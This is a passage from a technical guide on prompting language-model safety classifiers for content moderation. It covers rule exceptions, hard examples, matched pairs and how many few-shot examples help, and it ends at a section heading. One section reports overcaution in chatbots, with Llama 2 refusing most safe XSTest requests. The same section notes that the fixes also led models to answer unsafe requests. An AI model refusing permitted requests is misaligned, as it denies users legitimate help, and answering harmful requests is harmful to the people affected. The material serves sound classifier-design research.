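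OpenAI advises policy writers to state which policy wins in a conflict. Here, the new rule could include its own exception:

```
A post that links to an outside shop is a violation (1).
Exception: if another member asked for a seller in the same thread, a reply that links to the author's own shop is safe (0).
```

The owner could instead decide that shop links are violations even in reply to a request. Either choice works, as long as the prompt states it.

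A general order of precedence can settle conflicts that nobody foresaw. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI systems, ranks matching rules first by assigned priority, then by effect, with "deny" above "approve" and "approve" above "allow", and only then by specificity, with specific rules above general ones. If the forum's two rules had equal priority, the ban on shop links would override the exception for requested sellers in every post with a link. Putting "deny" first makes a system stricter, so policy writers who use this order have to give exceptions a higher priority than the rules they limit.

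Some conflicts between rules are visible in their wording, but others appear only in real traffic. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) lists several kinds for systems that route requests by rule. In "structural shadowing", one rule's condition implies another's, so the lower-priority rule never takes effect. In a "probable conflict", the conditions differ but both hold for a noticeable share of real inputs. The forum's owner can't tell from the wording of the two rules how often they conflict, but can find out by counting how many past posts both answer a request and link to a shop.

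Even when a policy states its exceptions, classifiers often fail to combine the rules correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations. One set of policies had about 16 independent rules each. Another set added exceptions that can excuse a violation and conditions that can make a rule stricter, and averaged about 29 rules per policy. Each model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation violated, usually five or six. Some models did this both with the whole policy and one rule at a time, with the relevant parts already gathered.

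| Model and method | Exact matches, independent rules | Exact matches, with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |

When given the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost never got the full set right once rules could override each other. When it was given one rule at a time, exceptions and conditions lowered its score by only about four points. It can evidently apply an exception that appears alongside the rule it limits, but it struggles to find which of 29 rules affect which others. GPT-5.5 handled the whole policy much better than gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did, and working one rule at a time lowered its score on independent rules.

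Exact matching is a strict measure here too, and a platform that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule would see fewer errors. Judging each rule separately takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one, and someone has to gather the relevant exceptions first. An easier step is to write each exception under the rule it limits, as in the example above, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that layout on its own.

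When rules had exceptions, a common error was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it shouldn't apply. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with exceptions and conditions but made little difference on independent rules.

Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the policies in invented terms, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. When given the whole policy, no model matched more than 13.7% of cases exactly. The rewriting also lengthened the average input from about 2,800 to 4,300 tokens, so length may explain part of the drop. Still, the result fits the evidence from the deletion test that models often rely on familiar ideas of harm as well as on the policy text.

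### Relevant text and sheer length

OpenAI's advice to keep policies short is compatible with Beno's results, in which longer rules raised recall on nearly every model, because the two concern different kinds of text. Beno's lists settled borderline cases for the rule the classifier was applying. When a team adds a policy on another kind of harm, most of the new text is irrelevant to any given post, and the added policy causes false alarms of its own. Irrelevant text of the same length as *PolicyGuard*'s policy didn't raise recall, so length doesn't explain the benefit of a fuller policy.

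Even relevant detail eventually stops helping. *PL-Guard* (2026) tested increasingly detailed policies on XSTest while keeping the models and other settings fixed. Compared with a minimal policy, a detailed one lowered wrong refusals from 16.4% to 14.4% and harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, but a very detailed one brought no further improvement. XSTest has only 450 requests, so the gains amount to five fewer wrong refusals and three fewer harmful answers, which is too small a difference to show where the benefit stops.

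The best controlled evidence on the number of instructions comes from general writing tasks. In many benchmarks, prompts with more instructions are also harder in other ways. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) avoids this by adding instructions to the same task descriptions, and it uses a program to check each instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 specified words in a text. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply.

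These results apply only loosely to classifiers, because a writer has to satisfy every instruction in one text, while a classifier often needs just one or two of its rules for a given post. Even for writing, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet say how the number of instructions, the length of the answer and the position of an instruction interact.

No published test seems to vary only the length of a working safety policy, or only its number of rules, and report both kinds of error. *PolicyGuard* replaced the policy with irrelevant text instead of adding the text to it, so it doesn't show how much padding a good policy can contain before the classifier gets worse. A team can test the effects of length and number of rules on its own classifier by adding neutral text to the current prompt in one run and unrelated rules of the same length in another, then comparing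 both with the original prompt on the same labelled cases. If only the unrelated rules increase errors, shortening the wording won't help, and the team should split the policy into separate prompts or remove rules.

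## Choosing hard examples for the prompt

Even when a rule is clear, the classifier may get some posts wrong. The prompt's author can then add some of those posts to the prompt with the correct labels. These are called hard examples, a term that also covers labelled cases close to the line between posts that break the rule and posts that don't. Adding a hard example can correct the verdict on that post but make the classifier worse overall, because it may also change verdicts on posts the author never checked.

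### Three tests of hardness

People call a case hard when experts disagree about it, when the model is unsure, or when the model got it wrong. These tests often pick different cases. Suppose the gardening forum's classifier flags posts that score 0.5 or more, and three posts get these invented results:

| Post | Moderators' view | Score | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spare tomato seedlings, 50p each to cover the pots." | Split | 0.91 | Experts disagree |
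| "Your roses look hungry. My shop's feed would fix that." | Violation | 0.53 | The model is unsure |
| "You asked for a seller. I have pear trees at £12." | Safe | 0.94 | The model was wrong |

The classifier is confident about the seedlings post, although the forum hasn't settled its policy on sales at cost. It narrowly gets the rose feed post right, so a list of its errors would leave that post out. It is confidently wrong about the pear trees post, so a search for scores near 0.5 would miss it.

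In the Bluesky data that Majumdar and colleagues labelled, two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of 1,000 random posts and on 120 of 1,000 unmoderated posts chosen for their similarity to moderated ones. Posts that look like violations are therefore more likely to divide experts, although the annotators initially agreed on 88% of the similar posts.

How uncertain a model appears also depends on the method of measurement. In *MarginSel*, Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every label that might apply to a text. Mistral 7B listed more than one for 96% of texts about distorted thinking, but for only 18% of medical abstracts. The instructions for the distorted-thinking task included "When in doubt, include the label", so the 96% probably overstates how unsure the model was.

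Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, measure a case's difficulty by running it with many random sets of examples and recording how often the model gets it right. If the model gets a case wrong with one set but right with most others, the case isn't especially hard, and a prompt writer who adds an example for it may be responding to chance. Their system then predicts which set will work for a new case, and attaches a warning if it finds none. On five classification tasks, it improved average accuracy by up to 3.4% over methods that train a model to select examples.

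### Hard positives and hard negatives

A hard positive is a violation that looks harmless, such as an advertisement phrased as a compliment. Including one in the prompt tends to make the classifier stricter, because it shows that harmless-looking posts can break the rule. A hard negative is an allowed post that looks like a violation, such as a customer's tip that resembles an advertisement, and including one tends to make the classifier more lenient.

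In *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, an early study of chat models, Ray and Bhalani (2024) used examples on the lenient side only. They gave four models the 250 safe requests from XSTest, which include questions about killing a computer process. Llama 2 wholly or partly refused 149 of them, but only 14 when the prompt included examples of good answers. For two of the other models, follow-up requests or added context worked better than examples.

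These figures are for chatbots, not classifiers. Ray and Bhalani wrote their prompts after seeing which requests failed, then counted refusals on the same requests. They gave no refusal rate for unsafe requests, though they report that their techniques led to full answers to some, including "How do I shoot someone?". The drop in refusals may therefore reflect greater leniency as well as better judgement.

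In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, most of the examples were violations. Besides testing written policies, Majumdar and colleagues gave models short label descriptions with ten examples of each of nine kinds of violation, plus ten safe posts. All the safe posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, so few of them can have been hard negatives.

When the prompt contained examples of typical violations instead of the full written policy, Gemma 4 caught 98% of the violations among posts that resembled moderated ones, up from 88%, and GPT-5.6 caught 95%, up from 86%. But the reported precision implies that false alarms also rose, from roughly 16% to 22% for Gemma and from 18% to 29% for GPT-5.6. Becoming stricter would by itself have raised recall to about 92% or 93% in both models, so the examples may also have helped them tell violations from acceptable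 posts. Gemini 3.5's results barely changed.

### One rule, three prompts

An author can avoid pushing the classifier in one direction by adding two examples that differ only in the fact that decides the label. Here is the forum's advertising rule with a hard positive, with a hard negative and with such a matched pair:

```
RULE IN ALL THREE PROMPTS
Advertising that no member requested is a violation (1).
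Advertising that a member requested is safe (0).

HARD POSITIVE ONLY
In a thread asking who grows pear trees: "I sell pear trees, £12 each." -> 1

HARD NEGATIVE ONLY
In a thread asking who sells pear trees: "I sell pear trees, £12 each." -> 0

MATCHED PAIR
In a thread asking who grows pear trees: "I sell pear trees, £12 each." -> 1
In a thread asking who sells pear trees: "I sell pear trees, £12 each." -> 0
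```

The hard positive alone fits the rule, but it also fits a broader rule that any reply with a price is a violation. A classifier that learned the broader rule would flag sellers even when other members had asked for them. The hard negative alone would also fit a rule that cheap goods are safe, or a rule that replies in a thread are safe. In the matched pair, both examples contain the same reply, so only the thread's question can explain why the labels differ.

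Even with this pair, the classifier might wrongly rely only on the word "sells" in the question. A second pair with different goods and phrasing, such as one with a thread asking where to buy a trowel, would make that less likely.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested a similar idea on simple recall tasks. In one task, the prompt paired companies with people, and the model had to name the person for a new company. If every company in the prompt is still run by its founder, the examples fit both "founder" and "chief executive". Accuracy was higher when the examples pointed to one rule than when they fitted several. This supports the reasoning behind matched pairs, but it can't show how much they would help a safety classifier.

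OpenAI's ready-made policy on dangerous challenges comes close to using matched pairs. One of its safe examples asks why a challenge involving an overdose of allergy medicine is dangerous, and one of its violating examples urges the reader to try the same challenge, so a classifier can't tell them apart by the challenge's name. The two aren't fully matched, because only the safe example is a question, and a classifier could rely on that difference.

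### How a classifier may interpret an example

Without hard examples in its prompt, a classifier might flag every offer to sell something. If only the hard negative is added, the classifier may treat it as an illustration of the general rule that requested advertising is safe, treat it as a narrow exception for requested pear trees, or simply match its wording. The prompt's author can find out which by running the classifier on other posts. The table shows the verdict expected under each interpretation.

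| Test post | General rule | Narrow exception | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a member who wants to buy a trowel: "My shop has them, come by on Saturday." | Safe | Flagged | Flagged |
| To a member who wants to buy a pear tree: "My nursery has them, come by on Saturday." | Safe | Safe | Flagged |
| To a member who asks who grows pear trees: "I sell pear trees, £12 each." | Flagged | Flagged | Safe |

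Only the general rule gives the right verdict on all three. The author needs to test several posts of each kind with and without the example, because a single verdict can flip by chance.

Models sometimes pick up the wrong feature from correct examples. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked them to judge whether new sentences were positive or negative. They replaced between a quarter and all of the examples with edited versions. For instance, "I can say" that a film is wonderful became "I can't say" that it is, and the label changed from positive to negative. Every label was still correct, but the models' accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below their accuracy with no examples. The effect was strongest in smaller models.

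Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal of meaning as part of the rule and applied it to sentences without a negation. The result is a reason not to fill a prompt with unusual cases when most of the traffic is ordinary. It isn't evidence against matched pairs, because the edited sentences replaced the originals rather than appearing beside them.

Weaker models tend to rely more on wording, as Beno found by removing command names from his lists.

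### Retrieving examples for each case

The examples can vary from case to case. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that searches a library for the two safe and two unsafe examples most similar to each new request, then gives them to the classifier with an explanation of each. Staff can correct a newly discovered error without retraining by adding examples to the library, and the change takes effect within minutes or hours.

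Chen and colleagues tested this on a collection that mixed unsafe requests to image generators with ordinary photo captions. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Adding 1,691 examples, drawn from separate parts of this collection and another one, raised the area from 0.229 to 0.791 on this collection and from 0.917 to 0.985 on the other.

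The large gain may not carry over to a prompted classifier, because Chen and colleagues trained theirs to use retrieved examples. The first collection was also easier than it looks, since every safe case in it was a photo caption, so a classifier could learn to recognise captions without learning anything about safety.

Ambati and colleagues compared several ways of choosing examples. Their "hard" examples were texts for which the model had listed the same possible labels as for the new case. The table shows each method's F1 score, averaged over four models, three classification tasks and five prompt sizes.

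| Choice of examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 45.8% |
| Hard only | 48.5% |
| Similar to the case | 49.5% |
| Mix of hard and similar | 49.8% |

Hard examples beat random ones in 49 of the 60 comparisons, but they beat similar ones in only 15. They helped most on the texts about distorted thinking, where the labels overlap most, though similar examples did better there too. The mix has no clear advantage over similar examples alone. For one task, the paper lists identical results for two models with similar examples, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The tasks concerned moods and medical topics, not safety.

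In content moderation, Majumdar and colleagues found that most of their models did best when the examples in the prompt were typical violations, and much worse when they were the violations most similar to the post under review. The similar examples led the models to flag too many posts, especially as rude.

The choice of safe examples may explain the difference. For an irritable but permitted post, the most similar violation may look nearly identical, while the most similar safe example still comes from a university or news outlet. The prompt then contains hard positives but no equally hard negatives. Adding ordinary users' permitted posts to the safe examples would directly test this explanation.

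A retrieval system may also return several near copies of one post. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) describes a moderation method that instead selects examples that together cover the main features of the new post. It puts the most relevant example last, next to the new post.

### Finding and writing boundary cases

Random traffic contains few boundary cases, so posts that resemble already moderated ones are a richer source of hard examples. In the Bluesky data, 1,000 such posts that had not been moderated included about 350 missed violations and 650 harmless posts. Many of the harmless posts would make good hard negatives.

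Another way to get hard examples is to write them. XSTest made small edits to safe requests to create unsafe counterparts, such as changing killing a process to killing a person. Language models can do this in bulk, and models did something similar when they wrote Beno's lists of examples and counterexamples. A person should still check each label, because a small edit doesn't always change whether a request is safe. The two versions should also match in length and tone, or the classifier may rely on style, as it could with the photo captions.

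The classifier's own errors are the most obvious source of hard examples, but a team knows only about the ones somebody noticed. If users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and nobody reviews the posts that stay up, nearly all the known errors will be false alarms. Adding these to the prompt would give it mostly hard negatives and make the classifier more lenient, even if misses were the bigger problem.

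### Wrong and disputed labels

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing every label in their library and removing the explanations. The classifier changed its judgment on 99.5% of the safe requests it had previously judged correctly, but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones it had judged correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the model they built the classifier on.

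This suggests that mislabelling a harmless example as a violation can do more damage than the reverse. Violating examples may also have a stronger effect than safe ones, in which case a matched pair could still make a classifier somewhat stricter. But a library with every label reversed is an extreme case, and models differ. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared correct labels with systematically swapped ones on ordinary language tasks, and according to its subtitle, small models "cannot flip their labels".

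Past moderation decisions are a convenient source of labelled examples, but they include mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues took their violating examples from Bluesky's moderation decisions. When they labelled a separate sample of 1,000 moderated posts, they judged about 16% of them safe. If their examples had a similar error rate, roughly one in six had a label the researchers would have rejected.

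Some of those labels are better described as disputed than wrong. The annotators initially disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 moderated posts, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. In a later check, two of the researchers reviewed posts that one model had classified as rude and another as safe. They agreed on which classification was better only 40% of the time, so the label on such a post depends mainly on who had the final say.

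A disputed post can serve as an example of a rule once the policy's owner has settled the dispute in the rule itself. Until then, the post should stay out of the examples unless it shows the classifier when to send a case to a person.

### Patching errors one at a time

Suppose the forum's classifier flags an offer of pear trees that someone had asked for, and the author adds the offer to the prompt as an example labeled safe. The next week, the classifier misses an advertisement for plum trees that nobody had asked for, so the author adds it as a violation. The classifier then flags a customer who mentions what a plum tree cost, and the author adds that post as safe. All three labels are correct, but each of the first two examples may have caused the error that followed it.

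An example doesn't define how far it applies. Ray and Bhalani found that examples for one category of safe request usually fixed the rest of that category, while other categories needed their own examples. Adding an example to fix one case can therefore change how the classifier treats many others, possibly including unsafe requests with nearly the same wording. Retesting the original case won't reveal these effects, because the prompt now contains the answer to it.

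Retrieval makes a patch less likely to cause errors on unrelated posts, because the patch is added to the prompt only when a new case resembles it. But the cases that resemble a boundary case are often boundary cases too, and some of them should get the opposite label. Adding each corrected error alongside a similar case with the opposite label makes it clearer which cases the patch should apply to.

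Qiu and colleagues give a definition that helps in deciding whether to keep an example:

utility of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

A positive utility means the example reduces errors. Utility depends on the other examples in the prompt and on the cases used for the comparison, so an example that once helped may increase errors after a later patch. For a safety classifier, it makes sense to calculate utility separately for misses and false alarms. The pear tree patch could have a positive utility for false alarms and a negative one for misses, which a single error rate would not show.

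## Why more examples do not reliably help

The gardening forum's prompt has four examples, and its moderators have labelled several hundred posts. Adding 50 of those posts to the prompt looks like an easy way to reduce errors. The argument for doing so is short:

1. A classifier makes fewer errors, on average, if it learns from more labelled cases.
2. A prompted classifier learns from the examples in its prompt in the same way.
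3. So a prompted classifier makes fewer errors, on average, if its prompt has more examples.

The first premise holds up well for classifiers that developers train. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small general model, to detect illicit promotion, such as posts that sell drugs or forged documents. After one pass through 280 labelled texts, the model flagged 71% of harmless texts. After one pass through 4,480, that fell to 9%, and the model still caught about 99% of illicit texts.

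Examples in a prompt affect a model differently from examples used in training. In training, a program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model's weights over many steps to reduce the errors. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged. The model processes the examples once, as text, and predicts which label should come next. No step checks whether it would classify those examples correctly, so adding another example is not guaranteed to reduce its errors. The model has to interpret the examples, like the rest of the prompt, and it can misinterpret them.

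Besides the rule that links a text to its label, examples also show which labels exist, how to format the answer, what the texts look like and how common each label is. Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), found that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely lowered accuracy on several classification tasks. This suggests that the models had mostly been using information other than the rule.

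Labels matter more in some settings. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from 32 examples, Mistral's false-positive rate rose from 8% to 42%, and its F1 fell below its score with no examples. When they swapped the two labels, Mistral did badly with fewer than 16 examples, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels. With enough examples, a model can pick up a rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the labels.

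### What happens as the number grows

Besides Wu and colleagues, one other group varied the number of examples on safety tasks. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested three small models on toxic comments and spam, as well as negative film reviews. Three further studies used tasks unrelated to safety. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) sorted software requirements in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) classified rows of tables, such as bank records, in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) sorted news articles by topic in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*

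| Study | Task | Effect of more examples on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Illicit or harmless (safety) | Levels off after 16–32 in most models |
| Wu and colleagues | Harmless or one of 12 illicit categories (safety) | Still rising at 128 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Toxic or harmless (safety) | With random examples, one model is best at 128 and two at 8 |
| Tang and colleagues | Two kinds of software requirement | Four of seven models peak at about 5–20, then decline |
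| Yuan and colleagues | Rows from nine tables | Declines after 16 |
| Dwivedi and Soni | Four news topics | Best number ranges from 0 to 8, depending on the model |

The models in the two safety studies all had 8 billion parameters or fewer and are now at least two years old. None of the five studies tested a decision model.

Tang and colleagues call the decline "over-prompting". They used up to 160 examples. The decline was clearest on the larger of their two datasets, which has about 6,100 requirements. Four models, including GPT-4o, peaked and then declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse from the start.

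However, the researchers chose the examples that shared the most distinctive words with each case, so each added example was less similar to the case than the ones before it. The decline may therefore come from the added examples being less relevant, rather than from there being too many.

The study of tables by Yuan and colleagues has a similar problem. They tested Mistral 7B with only 32 labelled rows, and their own method adds the easiest rows first, so its longer prompts also contain harder examples. They suggest that too many examples make the model overfit. Overfitting normally means that training has fitted a model's weights too closely to its data, but the weights here are frozen, so it would have to mean that the model relies on incidental details of the examples. They didn't test this explanation, but performance declined less for methods that also put written rules in the prompt.

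Dwivedi and Soni found the largest drop. The F1 of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 90.7% with no examples to 63.5% with two, then recovered to 78.5% with five. The F1 of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead rose from 52.5% with no examples to 86.6% with two, then fell to 55.3% with eight. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained at most 3.6 and 5.2 points, but with only 200 articles neither gain was statistically significant.

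### The evidence for using many examples

Examples have often helped a great deal on safety tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B prompted with 128 random examples reached an F1 of 97.1% on 1,000 toxic and harmless comments. BERT, an older kind of model trained on 4,000 labelled comments, reached 96.9%. The 97.1% is slightly optimistic because they chose the number of examples that scored best on these same test comments, but the prompted model still roughly matched the trained classifier.

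A few examples can also change what a classifier blocks. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama examples of spam and film reviews only, then tested it on toxic comments. With a short prompt, adding one or two toxic examples sharply raised the share of toxic comments Llama blocked. But Llama blocked over 98% of them without any toxic examples when the prompt already had many examples of other harms. This rate doesn't measure how many harmless comments Llama would also have blocked.

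They also tested the reverse case, in which a user doesn't mind toxic comments. In a short prompt, one or two toxic comments labelled benign were enough to make the classifier allow the category, but they worked less well as the number of other examples grew to 128. Four or more worked reliably. Stating in the task description that toxic comments are benign helped further. With that statement and eight examples, the classifier allowed about 99% of toxic comments even in the longest prompt.

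Wu and colleagues found that, averaged over 12 kinds of illicit content, 64 random examples raised Mistral's recall from 75% to 92% and its false-positive rate from 12% to 16%. A rough calculation under the usual assumptions suggests that the extra strictness alone would have raised recall to only about 80%, so most of the gain seems to come from better separation.

*Case as Judge* (2026) offers similar evidence. In its moderation test, a fixed set of examples raised both precision and recall in all five categories. For hate, precision rose from 50.9% to 65.4% and recall from 55.8% to 64.7%. The examples probably did more than make the classifier stricter, since that alone would normally have lowered precision.

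Wu and colleagues overstate how much examples in the prompt reduce the need for labelling. They report that a prompt with 200 examples nearly matched a classifier trained on 4,480 texts, and describe this as needing 22 times fewer labelled examples. But a search program chose the 200 separately for each case from the labelled training set, so somebody still had to label the whole set.

Papers disagree on how much examples help. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes three to five examples as a "critical lever for performance". *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that none of the prompts it tried with examples detected hate speech as well as its prompt without them. It doesn't give scores for these attempts, so it's unclear how far short they fell.

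### Little room to improve

A model that already classifies nearly every case correctly can't gain much from examples. Comparing models and tasks with different starting scores is one way to test this explanation. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with and without examples on sorting Ukrainian news by topic and predicting the outcomes of court cases, two tasks unrelated to safety. Ten of the models gave usable answers.

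The news results partly fit the idea that examples help more when a model has more room to improve. The smallest Qwen3 model improved from 35.8% to 73.0% and the largest from 57.8% to 72.5%. But on court cases the models started at only 20–39% and gained 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 24 on news. Ovcharov cut each example case to 300 characters to fit the smaller models, which may have removed the facts that decided the case.

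A model may also need fewer examples if it already understands the labels. Tang and colleagues relabelled one dataset to follow the current version of an industry standard, and every model then performed best with fewer examples than before. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. But the relabelling also cut the number of categories from 12 to 9, which may have made the task easier. Having little room to improve can explain why performance levels off as examples are added, but not why it falls.

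### Label proportions and order

Zhao and colleagues, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), traced much of the instability of prompts with examples to two biases. The model tended to favour the most common label among the examples and labels that appeared near the end. They measured the combined bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should favour no label on such an input, so they adjusted the model's other answers to cancel out any preference it showed.

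Another control is to fix the proportion of each label among the examples. Zhang and colleagues chose examples similar to each case, first ignoring their labels and then using equal numbers of each label. Balancing the labels raised Llama's performance on toxic comments from poor to good. Labels competed in a similar way in their unblocking experiment, where two examples labelled benign lost influence as more examples with the opposite label were added.

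Label proportions may also account for part of the U-shaped curve. Dwivedi and Soni used four news topics as labels, so any prompt with one, two or three examples left out at least one topic. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two examples, when at least two topics were missing, and improved as the examples came to cover all four. With eight examples, two for each topic, its F1 was still about 13 points below its score without examples, so missing topics can't fully explain the drop.

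A prompt with equal numbers of violating and harmless examples may suggest that half of all posts break the rules, when the real share is perhaps 1%. None of these studies compared balanced examples with examples in realistic proportions.

To isolate the effect of order, Wu and colleagues shuffled the same examples. With eight examples, Mistral's F1 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across orders, so two random orders would differ by about five points on average. That difference is as large as many of the gains that studies attribute to adding examples. With 64 examples, the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. When there were 13 labels instead of two, the standard deviation stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 points for most numbers of examples.

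They also grouped the examples by label. With 32 or more examples, grouping lowered accuracy compared with a mixed order. Mistral raised many more false alarms when the illicit examples came last. It raised far fewer when the harmless examples came last, though this risked lowering recall. The order seems mainly to change how strict the classifier is. If a team adds each week's corrections to the end of its prompt, the most recent kind of error may therefore determine that strictness.

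Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples, grouped by topic, for each prompt size, so their curves can't separate the effect of adding an example from the effect of that particular selection and order.

### Repetition and length

Two examples that make the same point add length but little information. To test whether repetition causes the decline, researchers could keep the number of examples fixed and compare near copies with varied examples. None of these studies did so, but Zhang and colleagues came close with one experiment. They made altered copies of 100 harmful texts of each kind and added some of the copies to a prompt that already had 196 ordinary examples. They then tested whether the classifier blocked other copies of the same text.

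Adding one altered copy to the prompt raised the share of toxic and negative texts blocked to over 99%, and adding more copies did not increase it further. The classifier blocked about 98% of spam with no copies in the prompt, but less than 90% with four heavily altered copies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these copies differed so much from one another that they confused the model.

Similar examples can also make models flag too many posts. Across all ten models that Majumdar and colleagues tested, the false-positive rate on random Bluesky posts was 28.7% with the most similar violations as examples, compared with 13.6% with typical ones.

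More examples also make the prompt longer, which might do harm whatever the examples contain. Ovcharov tried to isolate the effect of length. He measured how far the examples shifted each model's internal state, the numbers from which it computes its answer. He then replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again.

Random text alone produced 79% of the shift in Llama 3.3 70B and between 11% and 61% in the other models. The remaining shift, which Ovcharov attributes to the content of the examples, tended to be larger in models that gained more from examples. The rank correlation on the news task was 0.65 across ten models, or 0.50 without the most extreme model. This correlation counts against the idea that examples do harm by shifting a model's internal state too far.

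But the study doesn't report how accurate the models were with random text in the prompt, so the control can't show whether length lowers accuracy. A second experiment with Llama 3.3 70B gives more direct evidence. Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to them when it gave its answer. Accuracy on news was 59.3%, compared with 55.9% when the model could attend to the examples and 58.3% when the prompt had none.

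If length were the problem, blocking attention to the examples should have left accuracy low. Instead, the model classified seven more of the 204 texts correctly. That gain and the original loss in accuracy from adding the examples were both tiny, though, and the loss wasn't statistically significant. The block was also incomplete, because the model could still use the examples while processing the news text.

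Wu and colleagues tested whether a model can find a relevant example in a long prompt. They put an exact copy of the test case, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Llama, Mistral and one Phi-3 model remained almost perfectly accurate. Qwen2.5 7B improved at first, then got noticeably worse as the prompt grew. An exact copy is easier to use than a similar example, so the models that stayed accurate might still struggle with realistic prompts. Length therefore seems to be a problem for some models, but not a general explanation for why more examples do not reliably help.

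### Answers that a program misreads

The answer-matching objection applies here too, because examples can change how a model phrases its answer. Dwivedi and Soni noticed this with Llama 3.3 70B, which often wrote an explanation instead of a single topic. With five examples in the prompt, their first extraction program found no label in 76% of answers, and the measured F1 was 25.6%. A better program cut failures to 2% and raised F1 to 78.5%, so the measurement error was larger than the real decline they were studying.

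They conclude that the remaining U-shaped curve reflects real classification errors, because the new program almost always finds a label. However, the program takes the first topic name in the answer, which may not be the model's verdict. An answer that begins "This article about the business of football" would count as Business even if it then chose Sports. They also capped answers at 20 tokens, so a long explanation could end before it reached a verdict. Their account of the first program also has a problem, because the code they print should have found the topic in their example of a failure.

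A scoring problem may therefore still explain part of the curve. Ovcharov tested a compressed version of the same model and found that adding examples caused much smaller losses, 2.5 percentage points on news and 1.0 on court cases. The tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that the 27-point figure overstates the drop.

Zhang and colleagues restricted answers to the allowed labels throughout, which controls for formatting errors more cleanly. Mistral 7B's F1 on toxic comments still peaked at 8 random examples and then fell, so formatting can't explain that decline. Llama 3.1 8B, however, did best on the same task with 128 examples. When Dwivedi and Soni let the same model write freely, its performance collapsed at 8 examples, which they attribute to malformed answers. A decision model writes no text, so it avoids malformed answers but not the other causes of decline.

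### When added examples are likely to pay

The first one or two examples help most when the model doesn't yet answer in the right form. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points on news topics from its first example, while the models that already followed the instructions gained little. Examples are less likely to help a classifier that already returns valid labels and does well on boundary cases.

Examples are also more useful when there are many labels. A few examples may be enough to mark the boundary of a yes-or-no rule, but a policy with 13 categories has many more boundaries. Wu and colleagues found that classification into 13 categories was still improving at 128 examples.

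Adding an example of a kind of violation the prompt doesn't yet cover tends to help more than adding another example of a kind it already covers. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaving one illicit category out of the examples at a time. The table gives Mistral's recall on the category they left out.

| Illicit category | No examples | Examples of other categories only | Examples of this category too |
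|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Fraud | 51% | 88% | 94% |
| Surrogacy | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Money laundering | 85% | 76% | 91% |
| Advertisement | 73% | 63% | 92% |

A long list of examples can make a classifier worse at catching a category that the list omits. Examples of other categories were enough for the classifier to catch hacking, but they hardly helped with surrogacy. They lowered recall for money laundering and advertisement, perhaps because the model treated the listed kinds of illicit content as the only ones.

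The examples should also come from the same kind of traffic as the cases being classified. With 48 examples from public datasets, Zhang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 88.7% on test cases from those datasets, but 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Using Mastodon posts as examples, with a written reason for each label, raised the F1 on Mastodon to 87.5%. Some of that gain may come from how they built the Mastodon test. They chose half of its posts from those the model had flagged using examples from public datasets, so the test contained an unusually large share of the false alarms that such examples cause.

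If a classifier makes errors because the prompt never defines its labels, defining them may help more than adding examples. When Zhang and colleagues combined toxicity, spam and negative sentiment under the single label "harmful", Llama flagged too many harmless texts even with 192 examples. Adding label definitions lowered the false-positive rate without lowering recall and raised F1 from 91.8% to 93.4%.

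A team can choose how many examples to include by testing prompts with 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, using several random selections and orders at each size. Once doubling the number changes recall and the false-positive rate less than changing the selection or order does, further examples mostly add computation, because the model has to process all of them again for every case.

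## Testing a prompt change on labelled cases

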